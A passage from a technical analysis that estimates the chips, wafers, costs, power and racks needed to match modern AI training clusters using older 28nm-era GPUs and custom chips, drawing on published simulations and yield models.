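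Tensor parallelism splits the weight matrices across chips. Each chip multiplies by its own piece, which gives only part of each sum. The chips therefore have to combine these parts at every layer, once in the forward pass and again in the backward pass, when they compute the gradients.

Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a different set of layers, and each chip passes its results to the next, like a station on an assembly line.

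Erdil and Schneider-Joseph give each method's total traffic per training step. P is the number of weights, b the number of tokens in the batch, L the number of layers, and m and f the two dimensions of the weight matrices.

| Method | Split into | Numbers sent per step |
|---|---|---|
| Data | D copies | 2P(D − 1) |
| Pipeline | S stages | 2bm(S − 1) |
| Tensor | T slices | about 8bL√(m × f × T) |

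Data and pipeline traffic rise in proportion to the number of pieces, while tensor traffic rises with its square root but starts from a much higher level. Smaller chips need more traffic in total because a chip's share of a matrix multiplication is like a block, with the arithmetic as its volume and the traffic as its surface. Cutting the block into more pieces adds surface but leaves the total volume unchanged.

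Engineers therefore use all the methods together. For a fixed model and batch, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph find that the cheapest mix has D and S growing as the fourth root of the number of chips, and T as the square root. Total traffic then grows only as the fourth root:

- one H100 → 17 port dies: traffic × 17^¼ ≈ 2.0
- one H100 → 145 M40s: traffic × 145^¼ ≈ 3.5

An H100 typically has 100 GB/s of bandwidth to other machines, counting both directions. To be as well connected, 145 M40s would need 350 GB/s in total, or 2.4 GB/s each. That is about 10 gigabits a second each way, which an ordinary network link can carry. The port's dies would need faster links, at about 12 GB/s each, or 48 gigabits a second each way. If those dies had only one H100's network capacity to share, and the H100 cluster was already running at the limit of its network, utilisation would halve. Adding links would probably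 be cheaper than making twice as many dies.

Pipelines also leave chips idle, because the later stages have nothing to do until the first results reach them. Engineers reduce the idle time by splitting the batch into microbatches. With S stages and m microbatches, chips are idle for (S − 1) ÷ (S − 1 + m) of the time, which is about a third for 32 stages and 64 microbatches. A schedule published in 2024 fills the gaps with other work and removes the idle time once there are at least 63 microbatches. It needs roughly twice the memory, but old chips have memory to spare.

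Data parallelism is limited instead by batch size. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, but beyond a certain size the extra accuracy helps little. Researchers disagree on how quickly that size grows as models improve. Under Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's default assumption, H100 clusters start to lose efficiency in three-month training runs above about 2 × 10²⁸ operations. If the useful batch size grows faster, at a rate they consider rather optimistic, the threshold rises to 3 × 10³³.

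### Sixteen million graphics cards from 2012

In 2012, three researchers trained AlexNet, the network that set off the deep-learning boom, on two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards. Erdil and Besiroglu (2024), in *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator*, asked how large a model someone could have trained with an unlimited budget for those cards. Their simulator, released by Epoch AI, tries the possible ways of dividing a training run across a cluster and picks the fastest. It uses the same model of memory and network traffic as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's paper.

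The GTX 580 is a 40nm chip, so it is a harder test than 28nm. These are the main inputs:

| Input | Value | Marked as a guess? |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit operations a second | 1.581 trillion | No |
| Memory | 3 GB | No |
| Memory speed | 192.4 GB/s | No |
| Cards in one machine | 8 | No |
| Link between cards in a machine | 8 GB/s per card | No |
| Link between machines | 1 GB/s per card | No |
| Share of peak that a card can sustain | 85% | Yes |
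| Delay in starting a matrix multiplication | 22.5 microseconds | Yes |
| Network delay, within and between machines | 5 microseconds | Yes |

The tool expects a GPU with tensor cores, which the GTX 580 doesn't have, so Erdil and Besiroglu adjusted one setting until the total matched the card's published throughput. The number of cards in a machine and the network speed between machines are mostly design choices. One gigabyte a second per card works out to 32 gigabits a second each way for a machine, which high-end networks of the time could carry.

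In the simulation, the largest three-month training run that kept the cards above 80% utilisation was 10²⁶ operations, which would have taken 16 million cards. At about $300 each, the cards would have cost around $5 billion. Erdil and Besiroglu put the real cost of the GPUs behind GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at around $400 million.

The cheapest layout had 1,024 copies of the model, each split into 32 pipeline stages with 512 cards per stage, for a total of 16,777,216 cards. Each copy would run on 16,384 cards with a combined 49 TB of memory. By the paper's rule of thumb, a conventional model trained with 10²⁶ operations has about 0.9 trillion weights. At 32 bits each, the weights take up 3.7 TB, which leaves ample room for gradients and everything else.

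Erdil and Besiroglu don't discuss electricity. TechSpot's *Nvidia GeForce GTX 580* lists a maximum of 244 W for the 1.5 GB version of the card. If the 3 GB version drew the same, 16.8 million cards would draw about 4.1 GW, more than three times the IT power of Colossus 2. TechSpot also gives a launch price of $499. At that price the cards would cost $8.4 billion, although a buyer of that many would presumably get a discount.

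### How well the result holds up

At full speed for three months, the cards would do about 2 × 10²⁶ operations, twice what a run of 10²⁶ needs. Part of the gap arises because the threshold is 80% of what a card can sustain, which is itself 85% of its theoretical peak, so the threshold is 68% of peak. At that rate the run would finish in 64 days. The rest of the gap probably comes from the tool's search, which accepts only certain cluster sizes. Half as many cards would take 128 days and miss the deadline. If so, about 12 million cards would be enough, rather than 16 million.

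The network is the tightest constraint, and a formula in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's paper gives a separate check on it. A machine keeps up with its network only if its piece of each weight matrix is at least this many numbers on a side:

4 × (multiply-accumulates a second) ÷ (3 × numbers received a second)

For eight GTX 580s this comes to 4 × 6.3 trillion ÷ (3 × 1 billion) ≈ 8,400. A model with 0.9 trillion weights and the paper's default proportions would have matrices of about 20,000 × 80,000. Spread over the 64 machines in a tensor-parallel group, each piece would be about 5,000 on a side. Because that is smaller than 8,400, the cards would run at only about 60% of peak. This is close to the simulation's 68%, given how rough the formula is. The run would take 74 days, still within three months.

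These old cards do so well partly because slow chips can work with slow links. An H100 server does three times as much arithmetic as a GTX 580 machine for each number its network delivers, so it would need pieces of about 26,000 on a side.

The result doesn't depend much on the three guesses. With 64 microbatches, each matrix multiplication in this run would take about 0.7 milliseconds, so the two delays together add around 4%. Doubling them wouldn't change the conclusion. If a card could sustain only 60% of its peak instead of 85%, the same cluster would still finish in almost exactly three months.

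The omissions are more serious. Erdil and Besiroglu say their simulation assumes "ideal conditions", and the underlying model assumes that chips never fail. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect real training runs to do no better than their model predicts. They thought failures would be "nontrivial but likely manageable" in clusters of a million GPUs or more, but this cluster would be at least sixteen times that size and use older cards.

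The simulation also leaves out the host machines. With eight cards per host, the cluster would need 2.1 million hosts. Google's two-processor servers from 2015 drew up to 504 W without accelerators, so similar hosts would add about 1 GW.

The model also includes little detail on how to wire the machines together. A standard tree of switches that gives every machine full speed to every other would need four layers of 64-port switches to reach 2.1 million machines, or about 229,000 switches and 8.4 million cables. If each switch drew 300 W, they would add only about 70 MW, so the main burden would be building and maintaining the network. A cheaper design should be possible, because the heaviest traffic stays within groups of 64 machines and only the gradients have to cross the whole cluster, once per step.

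Software is less of an obstacle now than it would have been in 2012. The simulation relies on methods for dividing models across chips that people worked out years after AlexNet, but anyone falling back on old chips today would already have those methods.

The 16 million cards would also provide only about 27,000 H100e of peak throughput, roughly a quarter of Cluster A, because it takes 626 GTX 580s at 1.58 TFLOPS each to match one H100. They would use 153 kW per H100e, compared with 36 kW for the M40. Matching the cluster's total throughput would take about 1 GW of M40s or 110 to 190 MW of port dies.

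The simulation is most relevant to 28nm in its chip count, which is roughly what Cluster A would need in M40s and Cluster B in port dies (17 million). The M40 is 4.3 times as fast as a GTX 580 and the port die 37 times as fast, so both would need links faster than 1 GB/s to stay as busy. If the network can't keep up, adding chips still helps, but each one adds less. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilisation to fall roughly in inverse proportion to the third or fourth root of the number of chips, so ten times as many chips would do about five times as much work. Once the delay in sending messages becomes the limit, adding chips does not increase the work done.

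At 10²⁶ operations, the GTX 580 run would have been about five times the size of GPT-4's training run and a fifth of Grok-3's. Epoch AI estimates that training took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4 and 6.4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4.5, released in early 2025. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4, also from 2025, is 1.5 × 10²⁶, but it labels that figure speculative. It is more confident in its estimate of 4.6 × 10²⁶ for Grok-3, xAI's 2025 model. At the simulated pace, the same cards would need about ten months to match Grok-3.

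Epoch AI's list ends in mid-2025, but the size of the newest sites gives an upper limit on the size of training runs in 2026. Cluster B would do about 4 × 10²⁷ operations in three months at half its peak speed, 40 times as many as the GTX 580 run. Actual training runs may be well below that.

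## How many wafers would the chips take?

At a moderate defect rate, making the 14.5 million M40s that match Cluster A would take about 284,000 wafers, and making the 1.7 million port dies would take about 33,000. A large existing factory could process the wafers for the port in about three weeks. A factory making 1,000 wafers a month would need nearly three years, and a pilot line making 30 a month would need about 90 years.

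Memory chips come from separate wafers, which increase the port's total by about 50% if the builder can get fast graphics memory.

### From a wafer to working dies

A 300mm wafer has an area of 70,686 mm². Dividing that by the area of a die gives too high a count, because rectangles don't fit neatly into a circle and any die that overhangs the edge is useless. A common formula subtracts the dies lost around the rim:

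dies per wafer = π(d ÷ 2)² ÷ S − πd ÷ √(2S)

Here d is the diameter of the wafer and S the area of a die. The second term is the wafer's circumference divided by the diagonal of a square die. For a 600 mm² die, about the size of the M40's:

70,686 ÷ 600 − 942 ÷ 34.6 ≈ 118 − 27 ≈ 90 dies

Factories also leave a thin ring at the wafer's edge unused. Epoch AI allows 3 mm for it, which lowers the count to 86. The difference is small compared with the other uncertainties, so the estimates below leave it out.

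Some of the 90 dies won't work, because a speck of dust or a flaw in a layer of metal can ruin a circuit. If defects fall at random, the chance that a die has none is

yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the die's area in square centimetres and D the number of defects per square centimetre. Engineers know this as the Poisson model. At 0.1 defects per cm², a 6 cm² die has 0.6 defects on average, so the yield is e^(−0.6), or 55%. That leaves about 50 good dies per wafer.

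Real defects tend to cluster, as Leachman (2014), in *Yield Modeling and Analysis*, explains. Clustered defects kill a few dies several times over and leave more of the others clean, so the Poisson model underestimates the yield of large dies. B. T. Murphy of Bell Labs dealt with this by letting the defect density vary from place to place. In the usual version it ranges from zero to twice the average, with values near the average the most common. Averaging the Poisson formula over that range gives

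yield = ((1 − e^(−A × D)) ÷ (A × D))²

For the same die this comes to 57%, or 51 good dies. The two models diverge when defects are common. At three defects per die, the Poisson yield is 5% and the Murphy yield is 10%. Leachman's notes recommend Murphy's formula for large dies when there is no data on clustering, and all the estimates below use it. It also agrees fairly well with an example for a newer process in *Wafer-scale Computing* (2023), which gives a yield of around 60% for a 510 mm² die at 0.09 defects per cm². Murphy's formula gives 64%.

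A defect density of 0.1 is a slightly cautious allowance for 28nm, counting both random defects and other losses. Du, Huang and Zardini (2026) assumed 0.03 to 0.05 for 28nm production in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors*, and at 0.04 the yield would be 79%. Factories also lose dies when machines drift out of adjustment or layers come out too thick or thin near the wafer's edge. In 2002–2003 Leachman and a colleague surveyed factories belonging to five chipmakers and found that these losses were about as large as those from random defects. If 28nm lines behave similarly, the yield falls from 79% to about 62%.

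### Logic wafers for each chip

The number of wafers is now the number of dies divided by the number of good dies per wafer.

| Chip | Die area (mm²) | Good dies per wafer | Dies for Cluster A | Wafers for Cluster A | Wafers for Cluster B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla M40 | 601 | 51 | 14.5 million | 284,000 | 2.8 million |
| 28nm port | 601 | 51 | 1.7 million | 33,000 | 330,000 |
| First TPU, INT8 | up to 331 | 128 | 2.2 million | up to 17,000 | up to 170,000 |

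The TPU's row assumes peak speed. At the 23% of peak that Google measured, Cluster A would need 9.5 million TPUs, or 74,000 wafers, more than twice as many as the port would need. The GDDR5 version would take roughly 20,000 wafers, allowing for its slightly larger die.

With the same yield and the die counts estimated earlier, the port would need about 67,000 wafers for Cluster A at 40nm, 175,000 at 65nm and 330,000 at 90nm. At 90nm, it would use slightly more wafers than M40s made at 28nm, even if the 90nm chips could run at the M40's clock speed.

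A modern cluster uses very few wafers by comparison. About 63 H100 dies fit on a wafer. Epoch AI puts die yields on advanced processes at 50–85%, and the yield of the packaging step that joins an H100's logic to its memory at 95–99%. A failed package also wastes a good die. At those yields, each wafer gives 30 to 53 finished H100s, so Cluster A would take 1,900 to 3,300 wafers. Cluster B would take ten times as many if it used H100s, and somewhat fewer if it used newer chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world made about 640,000 wafers on 5nm-class processes in the last quarter of 2025. At that rate, the logic for Cluster A would take less than half a day to produce.

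Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used about 12% of the world's 3–5nm logic wafers in 2025, according to Epoch AI. That is roughly 400,000 wafers out of a total supply of 3.2–3.5 million. Epoch AI's estimate that they spent $7.0 billion on those wafers implies about the same number. Building Cluster A out of M40s would take about 70% as many wafers as the four companies used for AI chips in all of 2025, and a port version of Cluster B would take over 80% as many.

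### Smaller dies waste less silicon but need more links

The port could use dies smaller than the M40's. Smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect and waste less of the wafer's edge. The next table shows how many thousands of wafers Cluster A would need at different die sizes and four defect densities, with the port's total silicon fixed at 17 × 600 mm² per H100e.

| Die area | Dies per H100e | 0.04 per cm² | 0.1 per cm² | 0.5 per cm² | 1.0 per cm² |
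|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 mm² | 17 | 24 | 33 | 187 | 680 |
| 300 mm² | 34 | 19 | 23 | 64 | 172 |
| 150 mm² | 68 | 17 | 19 | 33 | 61 |
| 100 mm² | 102 | 17 | 18 | 26 | 40 |

Die size makes a modest difference when defects are rare, but it decides whether the project is feasible when they are common. At 0.04 defects per cm², going from 600 to 100 mm² dies saves about 30% of the wafers. At 1.0, a wafer of 600 mm² dies gives only two or three that work, while a wafer of 100 mm² dies gives about 256. Higher defect densities are plausible for a new or badly run process. *CATCH* (2025), a cost model for chips built from several dies, uses 0.5 defects per cm² as its default.

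The saving requires more communication between chips. A port built from 102 dies per H100e would have six times as many chips to connect as one built from 17. Total traffic between chips would rise by a factor of about 1.6 under the fourth-root rule that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph derived. Each die also needs its own memory interface and edge connections, so the total silicon would grow a little, an increase the table doesn't include.

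Putting the dies together in one package would shorten the links, but some dies would fail to bond. *Wafer-scale Computing* describes a design in which each small die had over 2,000 connections. More than 99.99% of the connections were good, yet only 81.5% of the dies bonded successfully. At that rate, all 17 dies in a package would bond successfully only about 3% of the time. The paper also gives an improved figure of 99.998% per die, which would make nearly every 17-die package work. A builder without good packaging would do better to package and test each die separately, then wire the packages together on a circuit board, though the links would be slower and less efficient.

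*CATCH* found that the best die size depends on the process, its defect rate and the cost of assembly. For a factory with about 0.1 defects per cm², 300 mm² looks like a sensible compromise. It saves nearly a third of the wafers while only doubling the number of dies.

Designers can also salvage some faulty dies. An AI chip has many identical arithmetic units, so it can still run with a defective one switched off. Under the Poisson model, at 0.1 defects per cm², 55% of 600 mm² dies have no defects and another 33% have exactly one. If designers could salvage half of the dies with one defect, each wafer would give 65 usable dies instead of 50, and the wafer count would drop by almost a quarter.

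### What the wafers cost

Foundries don't publish their prices, so estimates come from leaks, interviews and models. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly raise quotes on advanced process nodes* lists rumoured prices for TSMC's processes. An industry interview published by In Practise puts the price of wafers at 28nm and older "clearly below $3,000". Du and colleagues assumed a higher price in their model.

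| Process | Tom's Hardware | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 90nm | $2,000 | |
| 65nm | | $3,500 (Du and colleagues) |
| 40–45nm | $2,600 | $4,200 (Du and colleagues) |
| 28nm | $3,000 | under $3,000 (In Practise), $5,000 (Du and colleagues) |
| 5nm | $16,000 | $17,500 (Epoch AI) |
| 3nm | $18,000–20,000 | $20,000 (Epoch AI) |

Prices for older processes may be rising. According to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly to Raise Sub-3nm Prices 3-10% in 2026* (2025), foundries with older lines had started raising prices again, led by SMIC, China's largest foundry.

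At $3,000 to $5,000 a wafer, the logic wafers for Cluster A would cost $100–170 million with port dies or $0.9–1.4 billion with M40s. The logic wafers for 100,000 H100s would cost $33–58 million at Epoch AI's 5nm price. So the port's logic wafers would cost perhaps two to five times as much as the H100's, though it needs 10 to 18 times as many. These figures exclude design, masks (the patterned plates that print each layer), packaging, memory and testing.

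Moving to an even older process doesn't help. At rumoured prices, a 90nm wafer costs a third less than a 28nm one, but the port would need ten times as many.

### Memory wafers

The chips' main memory is DRAM. A builder can count the DRAM wafers needed to match either an H100's 80 GB of capacity or its 3,350 GB/s of bandwidth.

Take a 4-gigabit memory chip, which holds half a gigabyte, as a typical part from the 28nm era, and assume that its die is 60 mm². That die size is a rough guess, and the wafer counts scale with it. The dies-per-wafer formula gives about 1,090 dies, and Murphy's formula at 0.1 defects per cm² leaves about 1,000 that work. By capacity:

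- 80 GB ÷ 0.5 GB = 160 chips per H100e
- 160 × 100,000 ÷ 1,000 = 16,000 wafers for Cluster A

The number of memory chips needed to match a given bandwidth depends on the kind of memory. A GDDR5 chip sends 32 bits at a time. The M40 reads 288 GB/s over a 384-bit bus, which twelve chips can fill at 24 GB/s each. DDR3, the ordinary computer memory of the same period, is much slower: a common chip moves 16 bits at a time, 1.6 billion times a second, which is 3.2 GB/s.

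| Memory | Speed per chip | Chips per H100e by bandwidth | Cluster A wafers by capacity | Cluster A wafers by bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDDR5 | 24 GB/s | 140 | 16,000 | 14,000 |
| DDR3 | 3.2 GB/s | 1,050 | 16,000 | 105,000 |

With graphics memory, capacity and bandwidth need almost the same number of wafers, and capacity sets the requirement because it needs slightly more. With DDR3, bandwidth needs 6.5 times as many wafers as capacity and three times as many as the port's logic. Cluster B would need ten times as much of everything.

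Training doesn't necessarily need all that bandwidth. In a job the size of Falcon-180B's, each port die's matrix blocks would be 3.5 times as long on a side as it needs with the M40's memory, so the port could manage with about 1.4 TB/s per H100e. Supplying that with DDR3 would still take 44,000 wafers, nearly three times as many as capacity requires. Bandwidth is therefore the larger requirement with ordinary DRAM, but graphics memory mostly removes the problem.

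Each M40 uses 24 of these chips for its 12 GB, so 14.5 million cards would take about 350,000 DRAM wafers, more than their logic would. The cluster doesn't need that much memory, and halving the memory on each card would keep its full speed and cut the total to 174,000 wafers.

DRAM also needs its own production line, because it stores each bit in a tiny capacitor that an ordinary logic process doesn't make. A 28nm logic factory can't simply switch over, so someone cut off from memory suppliers would need a second old factory equipped for DRAM.

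However, a port using GDDR5 on circuit boards would avoid two shortages that held back modern AI chips, because it would need neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four big designers used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of TSMC's most advanced packaging, but 12% of advanced logic. High-bandwidth memory made up 60% of their spending on chip components, $31.5 billion out of $52.1 billion.

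### How long a factory would take

The next table divides the number of logic wafers by a factory's monthly output. The first column uses 50,000 wafers a month, an assumed round figure for one large 300mm factory. For comparison, Epoch AI's estimates imply that TSMC made about 190,000 wafers a month on all its 5nm-class lines in late 2025.

| Logic wafers for | 50,000 a month | 1,000 a month | 30 a month |
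|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster A, M40 | 6 months | 24 years | 790 years |
| Cluster A, port | 20 days | 2.8 years | 93 years |
| Cluster A, INT8 chip | 10 days | 17 months | 48 years |
| Cluster B, M40 | 4.7 years | 240 years | 7,900 years |
| Cluster B, port | 7 months | 28 years | 930 years |
| Cluster B, INT8 chip | 3.4 months | 14 years | 480 years |

Wafers are a modest obstacle for a company or state that controls a large 28nm factory. The port version of Cluster A would take less than three weeks of the factory's capacity, and the Cluster B version would take seven months. The factory would have to put off its usual customers for that time. Epoch AI assumes that cutting, packaging and testing add about ten weeks between a finished logic wafer and the sale of a modern accelerator, and the port would need similar steps for 17 times as many dies. It would also need a finished design, which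 could easily take longer than making the wafers. Using the old M40 design would save that time, but would take up the factory for six months for Cluster A and nearly five years for Cluster B.

At 1,000 wafers a month, making the chips for the port version of Cluster A would take three years if the line has as few defects as a big one, which it may not. At 0.5 defects per cm², 600 mm² port dies would take 187,000 wafers, or almost 16 years. Using 100 mm² dies would reduce that to about two years, but would mean packaging and connecting six times as many chips. For a small factory, choosing a smaller die therefore matters more than almost any other design decision.

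Many small and older lines also use 200mm wafers, which hold only 34 dies of 600 mm², compared with 90 on a 300mm wafer. That multiplies the times by about 2.6.

A line making 30 wafers a month can't build either cluster in a useful time with any of these chips. If it made port dies, it would produce about 1,500 working dies a month, or 90 H100e, for a total of roughly 1,000 H100e after a year. Some of that output would eventually have to replace failed chips.

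## How many racks, buildings and megawatts would it fill?

Matching Cluster A with the 28nm port would take a site of 1.0 to 1.7 GW, compared with about 0.2 GW for H100s. With M40s, it would take almost 9 GW, more than New Zealand's peak electricity demand. Cluster B would need ten times as much in each case.

The port version of Cluster A would fill 35,000 to 61,000 racks at the density of an ordinary air-cooled data centre. Floor space is a much smaller problem than electricity.

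### Checking the method on H100s

For 100,000 H100s, multiplying up from chip power gave 145 MW of IT power and 203 MW for the whole site.

NVIDIA's *Planning a Data Center Deployment* rates an eight-GPU H100 server at 10.2 kW, or 1,275 W per GPU, so the servers alone would draw about 130 MW. In the same guide, an installation of 127 such servers with switches and storage peaks at 1.44 MW, 90% of it from the servers.

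Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, counted 700 W for each GPU, 575 W for its share of the server, and about 10% more for everything else. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues at Meta (2026) started from a fixed power budget and estimated, in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, that 150 MW would support 108,000 H100s.

| Basis | IT watts per H100 | IT power for 100,000 (MW) |
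|---|---|---|
| 700 W × 1.82 × 1.14 | 1,450 | 145 |
| NVIDIA's reference installation | 1,420 | 142 |
| Patel and Nishball | 1,400 | 140 |
| Ardestani and colleagues | 1,390 | 139 |

The four figures agree to within 5%, but they aren't fully independent because they all depend to some extent on NVIDIA's ratings. Patel and Nishball round theirs up to about 150 MW.

The power needed for cooling is less certain. Ardestani and colleagues planned for 300 kW of cooling and other mechanical equipment per 2.7 MW of IT equipment, a ratio of total power to IT power of only 1.11, but the cooling sometimes needed more on hot days. At 1.11, the H100 site would draw about 160 MW instead of 203 MW.

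### From old chips to a whole site

Google's measurements supply a server overhead for 28nm hardware. Jouppi and colleagues list a server with eight K80 dies at 1,838 W. The dies account for 1,200 W, so the overhead is 1.53, which happens to be the same as for Nvidia's GB200. Applying it to the 14.5 million M40s in Cluster A gives:

- cards: 14.5 million × 250 W ≈ 3.6 GW
- servers: 3.6 GW × 1.53 ≈ 5.5 GW
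- all IT equipment: 5.5 GW × 1.14 ≈ 6.3 GW
- whole site: 6.3 GW × 1.4 ≈ 8.9 GW

The port starts from 4 to 7 kW of chip power per H100e and goes through the same steps.

| | Chips, Cluster A (GW) | IT, Cluster A (GW) | Site, Cluster A (GW) | IT, Cluster B (GW) | Site, Cluster B (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 0.07 | 0.145 | 0.2 | 1.45 | 2.0 |
| 28nm port | 0.4–0.7 | 0.7–1.2 | 1.0–1.7 | 7–12 | 10–17 |
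| Tesla M40 | 3.6 | 6.3 | 8.9 | 63 | 89 |

These figures are probably a little high for the old chips, because the host computer in Google's server doesn't need more power when the cards do. If eight M40s replaced the eight K80 dies, the server would draw about 2,640 W, an overhead of 1.32, and the Cluster A site would need 7.6 GW instead of 8.9 GW.

The allowance for networking is also generous. In NVIDIA's installation, the switches that connect the GPUs draw about 80 W per H100. The port would need roughly twice the traffic between chips, so its switches might draw 160 W per H100e, plus something for the larger number of network ports. But the factor of 1.14 adds 860 to 1,500 W per H100e for the network, storage and management machines together. Correcting this would lower the port's total power by about 10%, which is small compared with the uncertainty about the chips.

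### The 8-bit chip

The first TPU is rated at 75 W, but Google put four of them in a server with two ordinary processors and rated the whole machine at 861 W. That is 215 W per TPU, almost three times the chip's own rating. Jouppi (2021) gives a similar figure, 220 W.

| First TPU matching Cluster A | Chips (millions) | IT power (GW) | Site power (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| INT8, peak speed | 2.2 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
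| INT8, with GDDR5 memory | 2.2 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| 16-bit integers, peak speed | 4.3 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| INT8, at the 23% of peak Google measured | 9.5 | 2.3 | 3.3 |

Counting the host servers removes much of the TPU's advantage. The TPU chips need 2.3 times the power of the H100s they match, but the TPU site needs 3.7 times as much. With eight TPUs in each server, the peak-speed site would need about 0.5 GW, if the host could keep up with them.

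The bottom row, where slow memory limits the chips, overstates the site's power draw because chips use less power while waiting for data. Google's TPU servers drew 384 W when busy. At that rate, the 9.5 million TPUs would need about 1.5 GW, similar to the port. The designers would have to decide whether to build for the 1.5 GW based on measured power or the rated 3.3 GW.

### Racks

How many servers fit in a rack depends on how much heat the room can remove. NVIDIA's guide describes racks with one, two or four H100 servers, at 10.2, 20.4 and 40.8 kW. According to NVIDIA's FAQ, two is the practical maximum in an ordinary air-cooled room, and three or four may be possible in a room designed for it. Ardestani and colleagues give a figure of 17.7 kW for a 16-GPU H100 rack at Meta. These figures make 20 kW a reasonable middle value.

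| Racks for Cluster A | At 10 kW | At 20 kW | At 40 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 14,500 | 7,300 | 3,600 |
| First TPU, INT8, peak speed | 54,000 | 27,000 | 14,000 |
| 28nm port | 70,000–122,000 | 35,000–61,000 | 17,000–31,000 |
| Tesla M40 | 630,000 | 320,000 | 160,000 |

These counts divide all the IT power by the power per rack, so they include racks for switches and storage.

Liquid cooling allows much denser racks. At Colossus 1 in Memphis, most racks hold 64 H100s, according to Lockwood. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis reports that a GB200 rack with 72 GPUs draws 123.6 kW. Ardestani and colleagues projected that each of those GPUs does the training work of about 2.5 H100s at full power. On that basis, Cluster A would fit in about 560 racks, and the port would need 60 to 110 times as many.

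Dense racks also need cooling equipment around them. Meta's buildings had no supply of cooling liquid, so its engineers spread each group of 72 GPUs over two racks and placed four more racks beside them to remove heat. Built this way, Cluster A would take about 3,300 racks, nearly as many as the 3,600 needed for H100s in 40 kW racks.

Liquid cooling would help the port less, because its racks would probably run out of space before they ran out of cooling. To draw 123.6 kW, a rack of port servers would have to hold 200 to 340 of the big dies, and a GB200 rack has space for only 72 GPUs. At 20 kW, a rack would hold four to seven servers with eight dies each, which is ordinary.

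### Floor area and buildings

A rack is about 0.6 m wide and 1.2 m deep. With its share of the aisles, it takes up perhaps 2.5 m² of floor, though layouts vary. At 20 kW per rack, Cluster A would then need:

- H100s: 18,000 m²
- 28nm port: 90,000 to 150,000 m²
- M40s: 790,000 m²

The port would therefore need 9 to 15 hectares of computer rooms, and the M40s would need 79 hectares. Halving the power per rack doubles the area. Electrical rooms, cooling plant and generators need additional space.

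Each of the five air-cooled buildings at Meta's site takes about 30 MW, at a power density similar to that of the port's racks. The port version of Cluster A would need 23 to 41 such buildings, and the M40 version about 210. Epoch AI estimates that each building at Stargate Abilene draws 147 MW including cooling, so the port would use as much power as 7 to 12 of them.

SemiAnalysis points out that space in a data centre costs far less than the electrical and cooling equipment for its servers. Epoch AI allows $12 billion per gigawatt of IT power for buildings, land and utility connections. That comes to $8–15 billion for the port version of Cluster A, compared with $100–170 million for its logic wafers and $1.7 billion for the buildings of an H100 version. A low-density site may cost less per gigawatt, but the buildings and power equipment would almost certainly still cost far more than the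 wafers.

Long distances would make the port's network more expensive. NVIDIA's design limits InfiniBand cables, the fast links between servers, to 50 m. The cheapest optical links reach about as far, and those that cover 500 m or more can cost 2.5 times as much, according to Patel and Nishball. If the port's computer rooms formed one square, it would be 300 to 390 m on a side, and many links would have to be the more expensive kind.

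The heaviest traffic would stay within groups of machines, as in the GTX 580 simulation. A group of 64 port servers would fill 9 to 16 racks at 20 kW each, so it could fit in one or two short rows.

### Which assumptions matter most

The port's estimate for Cluster A depends on several uncertain inputs. Changing them one at a time shows how much each matters. The baseline is 4.7 kW of chip power per H100e and a 1.15 GW site.

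| Input | Baseline | Favourable case | Unfavourable case | Site power (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number format | FP16 | INT8 | FP32 only | 0.8–3.4 |
| Utilisation compared with H100s | equal | 1.5 times | half | 0.8–2.3 |
| Chip power per H100e at 28nm | 4.7 kW | 4 kW | 7 kW | 1.0–1.7 |
| PUE | 1.4 | 1.09 | 1.6 | 0.9–1.3 |
| Server overhead | 1.53 | 1.3 | 1.82 | 1.0–1.4 |

Number format has the largest effect. About 2.4 kW of the 4.7 kW goes to arithmetic. An FP32 multiplication takes 4.8 times as many digit products as an FP16 multiplication, so a port with only 32-bit multipliers would need about 11.6 kW for arithmetic. An INT8 chip must do twice as many operations to match the H100's 8-bit rate, but each multiplication takes about a sixth of the energy, so arithmetic power falls to about a third. Both estimates are rough because they assume the power for memory and wires stays the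 same.

However, the number format is mostly a choice, and FP32 matters only to someone who has only old GPUs. Their site would need 8.9 GW with M40s, far more than the table suggests.

Utilisation matters most among the things a chip designer can't choose. Patel and Nishball report that AI labs get about 40% of the H100's 16-bit peak on the largest training runs. The port's memory is about 1.5 times as fast as the H100's for each unit of arithmetic, so the port might reach 60% if memory were the main limit. But much of the loss in real clusters comes from slow or broken parts that hold up all the others, and the port has 17 times as many dies, so a drop to 20% seems more likely than a rise to 60%. Halving utilisation to 20% wouldn't quite double the power, since idle chips draw less. Google's K80 servers drew 991 W when busy, against a rating of 1,838 W.

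The range for PUE runs from Google's 1.09 to about 1.6, the global average given by Uptime Institute, an organisation that certifies data centres. Uptime Institute assumes 1.3 for AI sites because most of them are new. Mytton's *Data center energy and AI in 2025* puts the industry average in 2007 at 2.5. A port site that inefficient would need about 2.1 GW.

If the format stays at FP16 and the other four inputs vary independently, the power estimate ranges from roughly 0.7 to 2.6 GW. The range is lopsided because utilisation could fall further below the assumed value than rise above it.

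A builder who is short of electricity can also run the chips below full power. In simulations by Ardestani and colleagues, lowering a GB200 GPU's power limit from 1,200 W to 1,000 W reduced its performance by 5%, but using the saved power to run more GPUs raised the cluster's total output by 9%. The port could gain more from the lower supply voltage considered earlier, which would reduce the Cluster A site's power to about 0.7 GW.

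### 40nm and 65nm

The table starts from the chip power estimated earlier for each node and applies the same overheads.

| Port made at | Chip power per H100e (kW) | IT power, Cluster A (GW) | Site power, Cluster A (GW) | Racks at 20 kW | Site power, Cluster B (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28nm | 4–7 | 0.7–1.2 | 1.0–1.7 | 35,000–61,000 | 10–17 |
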